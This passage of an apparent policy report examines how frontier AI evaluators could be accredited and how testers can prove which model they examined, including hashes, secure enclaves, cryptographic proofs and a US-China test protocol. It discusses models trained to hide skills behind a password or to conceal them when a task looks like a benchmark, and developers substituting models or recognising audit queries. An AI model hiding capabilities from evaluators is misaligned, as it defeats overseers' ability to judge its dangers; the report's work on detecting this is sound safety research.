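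Two related proposals in Congress had not become law by early December 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI (now CAISSI) license verifiers to audit frontier models twice a year. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, which would weaken one of their reasons to be careful. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would require an assessment every six months by verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses.

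| Measure | Status | Who approves verifiers | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Nobody | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (Public Act 26-100) | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | None |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | State attorney general | None |
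| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Audit twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Assessment twice a year |

Virginia has gone no further than commissioning a study of whether verifiers would be useful.

None of these measures deals with recognition abroad, and recognition at home is still patchy. Connecticut's officials have until the end of 2028 to recommend whether to accept other states' verifiers. California's agency must, where practicable, accept audits already prepared for similar rules, and the Illinois text accepts compliance with an equivalent federal regime. The federal proposals would at least produce one national list of verifiers, but the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, would control it. An American licence of this kind might reassure an American buyer but would do very little to reassure a reader in Beijing.

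### Guidance, certificates and levels of assurance

Accrediting evaluators requires a written description of good evaluation. The closest to an agreed description is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 and addresses outside evaluators in particular.

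The document is most specific about elicitation. An evaluator should split the test questions into three groups that don't overlap. It uses two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80% of the total to tune its prompts and settings, and the last 20 to 30% to produce the reported score. If an evaluator tunes and scores on the same questions, its prompt can suit those questions and little else, so the score overstates the model's ability. The Network also tells evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded, keep complete logs, and look into large differences from the developer's own scores. An inspector could check all of this from the evaluator's files, much as an assessor reads a drug laboratory's records.

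The Network's advice covers only tests with automatic marking, mostly tests of capability. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves problems specific to agents to other guides, though it notes that much of its advice applies to agents too. CAISI's most contentious findings about Chinese models came from these excluded areas, including the jailbreak tests of DeepSeek and the simulated network attack by Kimi K3. The document also offers only advice, while an accreditation body needs requirements that an evaluator can fail.

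ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. This differs from evaluating models, because a company with excellent procedures can still have a dangerous model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. That is discouraging for cross-border testing, because a rival government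 is worried about this kind of deception. A Chinese official who read a first-level audit of an American developer would still have to trust much of what the developer had told the auditor.

The levels describe an audit, so even an excellent evaluator could produce only a first-level result if the developer gave it little access. For the evaluators themselves, Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for different specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. A government would have the final say over its standards, but in cross-border testing it is unclear which government that would be.

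### A route through the general accreditation system

Countries could build an AI counterpart to WADA on existing accreditation systems. Anti-doping laboratories already need ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation as well as WADA's approval, and an AI evaluator could in principle apply for the same ISO/IEC accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues draw on the relevant standards, but the full route described here, including its use between rival states, is an inference from how accreditation works in general.

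An evaluator would begin by choosing a narrow scope, such as how well open-weight models running on its own computers can build attacks on known browser flaws. A national accreditation body would then send assessors, including specialists in that kind of test. They would examine the staff's training, the evidence that the method measures what the evaluator claims, the margin of error on its scores, and the evaluator's records and protection against outside pressure. They would also watch the staff run a test. This process can work for software, since laboratories that test cryptographic products already hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues also want narrow approvals. In their example, approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't automatically cover assessing cyber capabilities.

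The evaluator would also have to take proficiency tests. A different standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets competence and impartiality requirements for the organisations that run such tests. Using it would improve on the anti-doping system in one way, because the organisation running the tests would be separate from the accreditation body, whereas WADA does both jobs.

For recognition abroad, the evaluator would rely on the Global Accreditation Cooperation's mutual recognition arrangement, which accreditation bodies can sign only after other members have inspected them. The Cooperation took over this work in January 2026 from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum. It inherited ILAC's arrangement for testing laboratories, which China's national body, CNAS, had signed, as had several American bodies, including A2LA, ANAB and NVLAP. So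 the United States and China already belong to a common system for vouching for each other's laboratories, although nobody designed it for frontier AI.

NVLAP would be an awkward accreditor for CAISI because both are part of NIST. If CAISI ever sought accreditation, it would do better to use a private American body, or better still one in a third country, as the Tokyo drug laboratory does.

The arrangement doesn't bind regulators. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts safety tests of children's products from laboratories in China that hold this kind of accreditation. But the Federal Communications Commission voted in May 2025 to stop recognising electronics laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries, regardless of their accreditation. Frontier AI looks more like telecoms equipment than children's products. Accreditation could give the US and China a common way to judge competence,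 but either could still refuse a competent laboratory's result because of who owns the laboratory.

### A proficiency test with planted skills

Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for AI evaluators, like those forensic laboratories take, but don't design one. Here is how one might work, with made-up numbers.

The examiner makes 40 versions of an open-weight model. It trains 20 of them in a dangerous skill, such as attacking one kind of software. It trains the other 20 for just as long on harmless material, so that evaluators can't identify the dangerous versions by the amount of training. Some of the dangerous versions show the skill readily. Others show it only with the right tools, or only when the prompt contains a password, which imitates a developer hiding an ability from testers. An evaluator that doesn't know the password may still bring out the skill by training the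 model a little more on similar tasks. Each evaluator receives the 40 files under code numbers, with the same deadline and computing budget, and reports whether each version is above an agreed danger threshold.

Scoring has to count both misses and false alarms, because an evaluator that called every model dangerous would never miss a dangerous one. Suppose three evaluators get the following results. The fourth column uses WADA's initial penalties from 2021, 20 points for a technical false positive and 10 for a missed drug. The last column swaps the two penalties.

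| Evaluator | Misses, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 20 | Points on WADA's scale | Points with the penalties swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 40 |
| C, which flags everything | 0 | 20 | 400 | 200 |

A scores better than B on WADA's scale but much worse when the penalties are swapped. The swapped penalties probably suit AI better, because missing a model's ability to help attack a power grid is worse than delaying a harmless model for a few weeks. Governments might see this differently depending on whose model was being tested, since the developer's government would worry about false alarms and the rival government about misses. Each government would be in both positions at different times, so they have a chance of agreeing on the penalties, provided they do so before anyone has seen a result.

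Twenty dangerous models are too few to measure an evaluator's miss rate precisely. Evaluator B found all 20, but an evaluator that misses 14% of dangerous models would also do so about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate of 10% or more with the same confidence, the examiner would need 29 dangerous models and no misses. Even 29 is optimistic, because the calculation treats the models as independent. If ten of them hide the skill behind a password, an evaluator that fails on one will probably fail on most of the others. Using many different hiding methods would be better than repeating one.

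Kalkar and colleagues would like to hide some tests of an evaluator in its ordinary work, like WADA's double-blind samples. This would be technically easy for closed models, because evaluators usually access them through the developer's online service, and the developer could serve an altered version at the same address for a week. But the developer would then be helping to test its own evaluator, and would know which week's results didn't count.

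### Why a model is harder to use than urine

An examiner can send exact copies of a model to any number of laboratories, and the copies don't degrade in transit. A model is better test material than a physical sample in this respect, but nearly everything else about the testing is harder.

A chemist can add a known amount of a drug to urine and certify the value, but an examiner can't give a model a known amount of hacking skill. Although the examiner knows what training it gave the model, the training may not have worked, or the supposedly harmless versions may have had the skill from the start. To find out, the examiner has to evaluate the models itself, and it could make the same mistakes as the evaluators it is marking.

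The examiner could get round this by inventing the skill, for example by making up a programming language with its own security flaws and training half the models to exploit them. The other half could not already know the language, although a very capable model might work it out if the evaluator supplied the manual. This would also be much safer than sending models with real attack skills to laboratories in rival countries. However, a skill added in a few days of training, like a drug added to clean urine, may be a poor copy of the real thing. It may be easier or harder to find than a skill that a model picked up over months of ordinary training.

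An entry process as slow as WADA's would be too slow for AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at the leading AI labs at about two months. An exam that took six months to prepare might therefore use a model three releases old, and a testing laboratory that passed it would have shown only that it could evaluate older models.

An AI result also depends on effort far more than a drug measurement does, so the examiner has to decide how much computing each evaluator may use. A fixed budget makes the comparison between evaluators fair, but the results may reveal little about what a well-funded attacker could get out of the model. Without a limit, the richest evaluator has an advantage. It would make sense to run the exam at two or three fixed budgets and print the budget on the certificate, so that readers can tell whether an evaluator that found nothing had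 searched for a day or a month.

Finally, a model, unlike a urine sample, may behave differently when it is being tested. The Network warns that this can happen when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and that the model may not mention it. An evaluator could therefore follow every instruction correctly and still wrongly report a model as harmless. The examiner could plant this behaviour too, by training some versions to hide the skill whenever the task looks like a standard benchmark. This would make the exam harder, but probably more useful.

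### Valid methods, payment and independence

An evaluator can competently carry out a flawed method. If every laboratory uses the same flawed cyber test, their results will agree but be wrong. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have research institutions establish whether a method works, and use accreditation to establish whether an evaluator can apply it. They point to nuclear regulation, where guidance calls for comparing a computer model's predictions about a reactor with experimental data. ISO/IEC 17025 also helps a little, because it requires laboratories to validate any method they design themselves.

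How well this works depends on the subject. In cyber security, an evaluator can check whether a model's attack works on the target. Nobody can run the corresponding experiment for a biological weapon, so evaluators rely on proxies such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks. In such cases, Kalkar and colleagues would have a verifier say openly that no reliable method exists, and would allow "insufficient evidence" as a valid result. This seems right, though a proficiency test would need to limit how often an evaluator can give that answer.

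Payment is a more familiar problem. California and Illinois both let a developer pay its own auditor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Neither state stops the developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen with AI. They would require developers to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. A developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Similarly, American public companies pay compulsory fees for the oversight board that supervises their auditors, and drug companies have paid for the US regulator's reviews since 1992.

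The fund is a good answer to shopping for lenient evaluators, and accreditation would be much less useful without something like it. However, a fund under American law would make evaluators independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but not of the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, which has the same problem. With only about five frontier labs to cover, the paper argues, this could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry. That may be true from an American voter's point of view, but to the Chinese government it would look like a larger version of the present system. To satisfy both countries, the fund's administrator probably could not answer to either one alone.

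Personal ties are a problem as well as money. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers, contract for them or know their staff. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning about "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers, which may lead them to share the same blind spots. They would bar evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their close family hold shares, and stop verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Their paper illustrates how small the field is, since its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all evaluators that such a programme might accredit.

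These rules deal with shares and jobs, but they can't do much about friendships or shared opinions. Very strict rules could also exclude everyone qualified to do the work. The objection is weaker between the US and China, because CAISI's staff are unlikely to be socially close to DeepSeek's engineers. But people will suspect a foreign evaluator of being too hostile to the developer. A proficiency test could show whether any hostility affects the evaluator's results, at least when it doesn't know whose model it is testing.

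The last worry is that early accreditation would freeze methods that are still poor, because evaluators who had spent money to pass the exam would resist changing it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the verification advocacy group Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, but that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, will. Competition could produce better methods, but if developers choose their verifiers, it could just as easily produce more lenient ones. Waiting for real outcomes is also a poor way to judge a verifier whose job is to prevent a catastrophe.

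Short approvals would offer better protection. An accreditation body could approve a particular test for, say, six months, and drop it once the leading models all score near the maximum or a better test comes along. Flexible scopes, like those of the drug laboratories, would let good evaluators update their methods between approvals. Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting gradually, by first requiring verifiers to show expertise and sound procedures, and requiring validated methods only as these become available.

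Under this approach, cyber tests of open-weight models are the obvious place to start. Results can be checked against known software flaws, evaluators in both countries can download the same model, and several institutes already run such tests. Tests of whether a model would deceive its developer are far from ready, and accrediting them now would give their results more authority than they deserve.

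## How can a tester prove which model was tested?

Even a competent, accredited evaluator can test the wrong model. A developer might submit a weaker version than the one it sells, or change the model the day after the test. Anti-doping programs in sport have a similar problem with urine samples, and they deal with it during collection, before the sample reaches a laboratory.

### How sport ties a sample to an athlete

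WADA's *International Standard for Testing*, in the version that applies from January 2027, describes how to collect a urine sample. An official watches the urine leave the athlete's body and keeps watching until the athlete has sealed it. The athlete chooses a kit with two bottles, A and B, looks for signs that somebody has opened it, and checks with the official that the code numbers match. The athlete then pours at least 30 ml into the B bottle and at least 60 ml into the A bottle, and closes both. A form records the code number, the time, any medicines taken in the past week and any complaints about the procedure. Both sign it, and the athlete can keep a copy.

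The organisation that collects doping samples logs where the bottles are and who has them, and normally ships urine within seven days. If somebody may have tampered with a sample on the way, the anti-doping organisation checks this chain of custody and considers voiding the sample. The bottles need numbered seals that show tampering, and an independent accredited institution has to test the design. Seals can still fail, as they did when Russian agents secretly opened bottles during the 2014 Winter Olympics.

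An athlete who chose the bottle, closed it and signed the form will struggle to argue later that the urine was somebody else's. AI developers should probably take a similar part in storing a copy of the model to be tested, although this is an inference from the sporting rules. If CAISI downloads a model and stores a copy on its own, the developer can later call that copy damaged or out of date, which it can't easily do if it has signed for the copy.

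### What identifies a model

A developer can change any part of an AI service at any time without changing the model's public name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists these parts as the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's), document retrieval, misuse filters, settings, hardware and serving software. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

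The best-known case of a developer entering one model in a test and releasing another occurred the same month. Meta advertised a second-place score of 1,417 for its new Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version customised to appeal to human voters, and it published the weights of a different version. Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena tightened its own rules. The released version later ranked about 32nd. The substitution required no hacking because the leaderboard had no effective check that the entry and the release were the same model.

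A dated version name doesn't prove which model was tested. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI provides to identify the configuration behind an answer. The steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. Many of these may reflect harmless moves between servers, but OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, so an outsider can't tell harmless changes from important ones.

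A custody record for AI would therefore have to include much more than a bottle number. This list adapts Ristea and Mavroudis's parts to a test of dangerous capabilities:

| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, and the numerical precision | Retraining or compression can change the score |
| System prompt | The full text, or a hash of it | The same weights may refuse under one prompt and help under another |
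| Tools | Versions, permissions and internet access | A model that can run code can do more than one that only writes it |
| Safety filters | Which ones were on | CAISI switched some off to measure American models' capabilities |
| Computing effort | Limits on text, time and number of attempts | More attempts mean more successes |
| Settings and serving software | Randomness settings, software version, chip type | Small numerical differences can change an answer |

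How much of the tested setup must match the public service depends on the claim. If an evaluator measures the most the weights can do, with good tools and no filters, the result is relevant to every service built on those weights. But a new filter or system prompt can immediately invalidate a claim about safeguards.

### Publishing a hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single number among a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer can publish the hash before testing starts without revealing the weights. Afterwards, anyone who holds the file can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

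Comparing hashes is almost enough to prove which model was tested when the model is open-weight, like GLM-5.2, because a laboratory in Beijing could easily check that its files matched CAISI's. Outsiders don't have the file for a closed model, so they have to trust whoever computed the hash. They also can't tell from a hash whether the server answering their questions has loaded that file. Even if Meta had published a correct hash of the experimental Llama, LMArena would still have needed a way to confirm that the answers it was receiving came from that model.

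Hashes are also too strict for some purposes. Rounding the weights to save memory may hardly affect a model's behaviour, but it changes the hash, just as retraining the model to hide a skill would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. It suggests secure audit trails, a version history that nobody can secretly rewrite, to show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. Making such a trail secure against a state remains an unsolved problem.

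*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a public agency using AI to score grant applications sign a list of hashes covering the model, the prompt, the scoring rules and the software, and store the list in a public log before scoring begins. In a cross-border AI test, the tester could add a hash of its questions. Neither side could then change its part unnoticed after seeing the result. Such a log would also have given outsiders a dated copy of CAISI's benchmark list for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a text is short, its owner should add a long random number before hashing it, or others could guess the text and check their guess against the hash.

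### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can connect a hash to a running model. Some processors can isolate a program in a "trusted execution environment", or enclave, and encrypt its memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software when the program starts and signs the measurement, and a remote party can trace the signature to the manufacturer. The signed measurement is called an attestation.

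The enclave's software can then hash the weights and include more of the custody record. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed statements that link the weights, the system prompt, each party's private input and the answer. A reader can check that all four belong together without seeing the weights or the inputs, but the attestation doesn't cover websites or other outside tools that the model uses during a test.

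Newer chips encrypt more of the data they handle. NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory or the direct links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart reported that the H100's secure mode worked only with a single chip, which is too small for a frontier model. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links.

The more serious weakness is physical access. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks extract secrets by exploiting the way the processor encrypts memory, which is identical every time for the same data at the same address. Correcting the flaw requires new hardware. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to reach the machine,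 but this gives little protection when the developer being tested owns the data centre. If the developer extracted the signing key, it could produce attestations for a model that never ran.

Proposals often avoid this problem through their assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to facts about large models, assumes that NVIDIA's chip is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents computers from a cloud provider, but not for two rival states.

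Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips would withstand an attack by a state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in similar security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Secure hardware is more practical between parties that mostly trust each other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

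### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that particular weights produced a particular answer, even if nobody trusts the computer that ran the model. The developer first commits to the weights, much as it would by publishing a hash. It then runs the model and computes a proof that every step followed from those weights. The tester can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights. Such proofs are very attractive to rivals, who need to agree only on the mathematics and the proof-checking software.

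The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published proving systems and finds that they take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word). Where developers also timed the model without a proof, proving was between ten and a thousand times slower. At those rates, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take between three hours and five days to prove. A hundred agent runs of a million tokens each would take between 23 days and almost three years on one proving system. Much of this work could run in parallel, but frontier models are larger than most of the models in these experiments.

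Proving time is falling quickly. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because of faster hardware. But *Sable* is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs could reveal something about the weights. *Sable* reports a similar proving time for FlashProve, another new system, which is zero-knowledge, for texts of 1,024 tokens, though agent tests are usually much longer.

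Checking only part of the computation is cheaper. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the developer commit to every intermediate value in the model's calculation. The tester picks a random value in the output and checks it with the formula

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights between them, and φ is a fixed function. The tester then picks one of the aᵢ and repeats the check, moving back until reaching the question. Checking isolated values at random worked poorly, because two models' calculations tended to differ only in the later layers.

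This method takes milliseconds, but every check reveals some weights and intermediate values. It also detects only models that behave substantially differently, so a model retrained to hide one narrow skill might pass. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also uses sampling, by proving some of a model's layers. It has worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in a single run.

With all these methods, the developer normally runs the model and makes the proof, so it sees the tester's questions even when they are meant to be secret. Cryptographic proofs could replace trusted chips for showing which weights produced an answer, but the tester would need another way to keep the questions secret.

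### Comparing answers

A tester can also compare the deployed model's answers with those of the model it tested, which requires no special hardware or help from the developer. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a method for catching companies that answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

In *API-TAIL*, the auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. Honest providers use different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above what is expected from the advertised model. If there are too many, the auditor flags the provider. An audit costs less than $0.16 in service charges and takes a few minutes of computing.

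*API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. That rate may be acceptable for choosing a supplier, but it is high for accusing another country's leading company of cheating. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The detection rate in one of these was zero, and it rose only to 7% when the older model wrote a quarter of the answers. This is discouraging because a rival would worry most about a close relative of the tested model, such as a version with a little extra training.

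*API-TAIL* also requires the advertised model's weights, which a foreign tester of a closed model doesn't have. The tester could instead save the answers from the official test and compare them with later ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares two services' answers in roughly this way, but acknowledges that a provider may recognise the audit questions and send only those to the advertised model. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of questions can catch a provider that has identified them and tuned its model to match. An auditor would therefore have to spread its questions across ordinary-looking accounts, places and times.

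Comparing answers is therefore best used as a simple first check, which could justify an inspection if the answers don't match. Matching answers would be weak evidence of which model was tested if the developer had a strong motive to cheat.

### Inspectors in the data centre

Inspectors could watch the developer run the test. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for immature technology, but inspectors may find it hard to know whether the code on the screen is the code that is running. Giving them enough access to be sure may also let them steal the model.

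Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself. One uses the security features inside AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips. Network taps copy some of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

Inspectors could check a developer's account of what its chips did by rerunning a random part of the declared work on computers they trust. If the declared weights and inputs don't reproduce the recorded results, the declaration is probably false. Inspectors could then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. These checks suit very large operations better than a single evaluation. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips running for months, and a short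 test on a substitute model could use less electricity than the sensors' margin of error.

A company's staff might notice deception that the equipment misses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a company would struggle to hide a second flagship model from all its staff. But swapping a file before a test might need only a handful of people.

None of these checks on a single test can show that the developer submitted its best model. A company could sign for a mediocre model, test it honestly and keep a better one for its own use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies look for signs that far more capable models are being used in the economy or the armed forces. They acknowledge that two of the most worrying uses, cyber operations and AI research, may be hard to detect.

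### A test between two countries

Suppose a developer in country X has a closed model, and a tester in country Y has 1,000 private questions about attacking computer networks. The developer won't hand over the weights, because the tester could copy the model. The tester won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for this situation. With the public log of hashes added at the start, the test would run as follows:

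1. The developer publishes hashes of its weights and system prompt. The tester publishes a hash of its questions and marking program.
2. An enclave starts from software that both sides have inspected. It creates a pair of keys, one for locking data and one for unlocking it, and keeps the unlocking key inside.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the software and the locking key. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the software is the version they inspected.
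4. The developer encrypts the weights and system prompt, and the tester encrypts the questions and marking program. Only the enclave can open them.
5. The enclave checks everything against the published hashes, runs the test and produces one overall score.
6. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the hashes, and the statement goes into a public log.
7. The developer runs its public service in an enclave that refuses to load any other weights. Users receive a signed statement with each answer.

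Without the last step, the score is for a model that the public may never use. A single score lets either side smuggle out very little secret information. A mark out of 1,000 carries about ten bits, while even the small model in the prototype, with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, contains about 32 billion bits.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. It was slow because its enclave ran on ordinary processors. At those speeds, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days on the prototype and 41 minutes on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

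They also had to compress the model to fit the available memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model running on the graphics chip, although differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. Their protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but the two may not be equally dangerous. A tester looking for dangerous skills should therefore insist on the uncompressed model.

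Both sides still have to trust the hardware. The tester needs it to report the true score and keep the questions secret. The developer also needs an honest score, since a false alarm could cost it a market, and needs the weights to stay inside. Whoever made the chip might have left a back door or kept a copy of the signing key, and whoever houses the machine can attack it physically. Working through the combinations gives the following fears:

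| Chip's maker | Machine's location | What the developer in X fears | What the tester in Y fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | Little | A forged score, leaked questions |
| Y | Y | Stolen weights, a forged score | Little |
| X | Y | A physical attack to steal the weights | A back door in the chip |
| Y | X | A back door in the chip | A physical attack to forge the score or read the questions |
| One run on each country's chips | Either | A leak from either chip | A leak from either chip |

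These suspicions are already part of US and Chinese policy. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied installing any. The United States has barred new Huawei telecoms equipment on security grounds since 2022. NVIDIA and Huawei have both worked on secure modes for AI chips, so each country has a domestic maker it would probably prefer.

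Running the test once on each country's chips would make a forged score easier to detect, since the two scores should roughly agree. But Schnabl and colleagues warn that each added type of hardware weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights or the questions. A chip from a third country might suit both sides, if it could run a frontier model and neither government suspected its maker of working with the other government.

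Baker and colleagues offer a more promising arrangement, which relies on physical security as well as chips. The tester supplies the computers, operates them and guards them against tampering. The developer controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people for storage devices as they leave. Even if the tester's chip had a back door, it could not easily send the weights out. This is the table's case of a Y-made chip in country X, with added safeguards against both tampering and theft of the weights. The developer should also insist on destroying the storage before the computers leave the room, although this is an inference from the arrangement.

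The tester would have to keep the questions off any screen the developer's guards can see. The developer might have to rewrite its software for unfamiliar chips, and an American tester could need an export licence to take advanced chips to China. These are considerable difficulties, but two governments that wanted the result could probably manage them for a few important tests a year.

The hardest compromise is between secrecy and a good test. If only a score leaves the enclave, the tester can't see where the model got stuck, and so can't use that to improve the elicitation. The tuning that the International Network recommends could run automatically inside the enclave, but how well it worked would depend on how well its programmers had planned for an unfamiliar model. Scher and Thiergart add that a good evaluation may involve retraining the model or examining its internal workings, and that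 such work is hard to specify in advance.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting human auditors see limited intermediate information, or using AI agents as auditors and wiping their memory afterwards. AI auditors look increasingly practical now that agents can do long technical tasks, but both countries would have to trust the agent, so they would also need to establish which model it was. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which a custody record cannot prevent.

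## What does a second test settle?

A score can be wrong even when the tester has established which model it examined. The obvious remedy is to test again. Anti-doping organisations prepare for this by splitting each urine sample between an A bottle and a B bottle. How much a second test settles depends mainly on who carries it out and which results trigger it.

### Opening the B sample

The laboratory analyses the A sample first. If it reports an adverse finding, the anti-doping organisation handling the case can request the B analysis in writing. In the 2027 laboratory standard, WADA asks the organisation to decide within 30 days if possible, and recommends that the laboratory do the B analysis within about 30 days of the A report. During a major event such as the Olympics, the timetable can be much shorter, with no postponement allowed.

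The athlete may attend with up to two representatives and a translator, and the anti-doping organisation may also send somebody. They watch the staff open the bottle, take portions and reseal it. The laboratory's director can let the athlete or a representative watch the rest of the analysis, but only the laboratory interprets the data. If the athlete doesn't come, an independent witness attends instead. The laboratory appoints this witness in consultation with the anti-doping organisation, although the witness is there to watch the laboratory.

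Before anyone opens the bottle, the athlete or the witness checks that the seal is intact and that the code matches the collection form. If they refuse to sign because the seal looks damaged or the codes differ, the laboratory must stop and ask the anti-doping organisation for instructions. If they refuse for any other reason, the laboratory records it and carries on.

The B analysis can confirm the A result without measuring the same amount. For a drug that the body doesn't make, the laboratory only has to find it again, even if the A result depended on the amount. For a substance that the body also produces, the B measurement must normally exceed the limit too. If the B analysis doesn't confirm the A result, the whole test counts as negative, and the laboratory should explain the discrepancy within seven days. WADA notes that the A result may still have been right, for example because the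 drug broke down while the B sample was in storage.

The B sample guards well against mix-ups, contaminated portions and chance errors. It also makes it harder for staff to frame an athlete by adding a drug to the A bottle, because the B bottle stays sealed until the athlete or a witness is present. But the same laboratory normally analyses both bottles, and WADA must approve any exception in writing. A dishonest laboratory could therefore falsify both results, and a flawed method would probably produce the same error twice.

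The B sample also catches almost no false negatives, because the laboratory normally opens it only to check a positive. A laboratory that hides a positive A result never has to open the B sample. A government that mainly fears missed dangers in a rival's AI models would therefore gain little from a similar second test, since it would recheck only the results that reported a danger.

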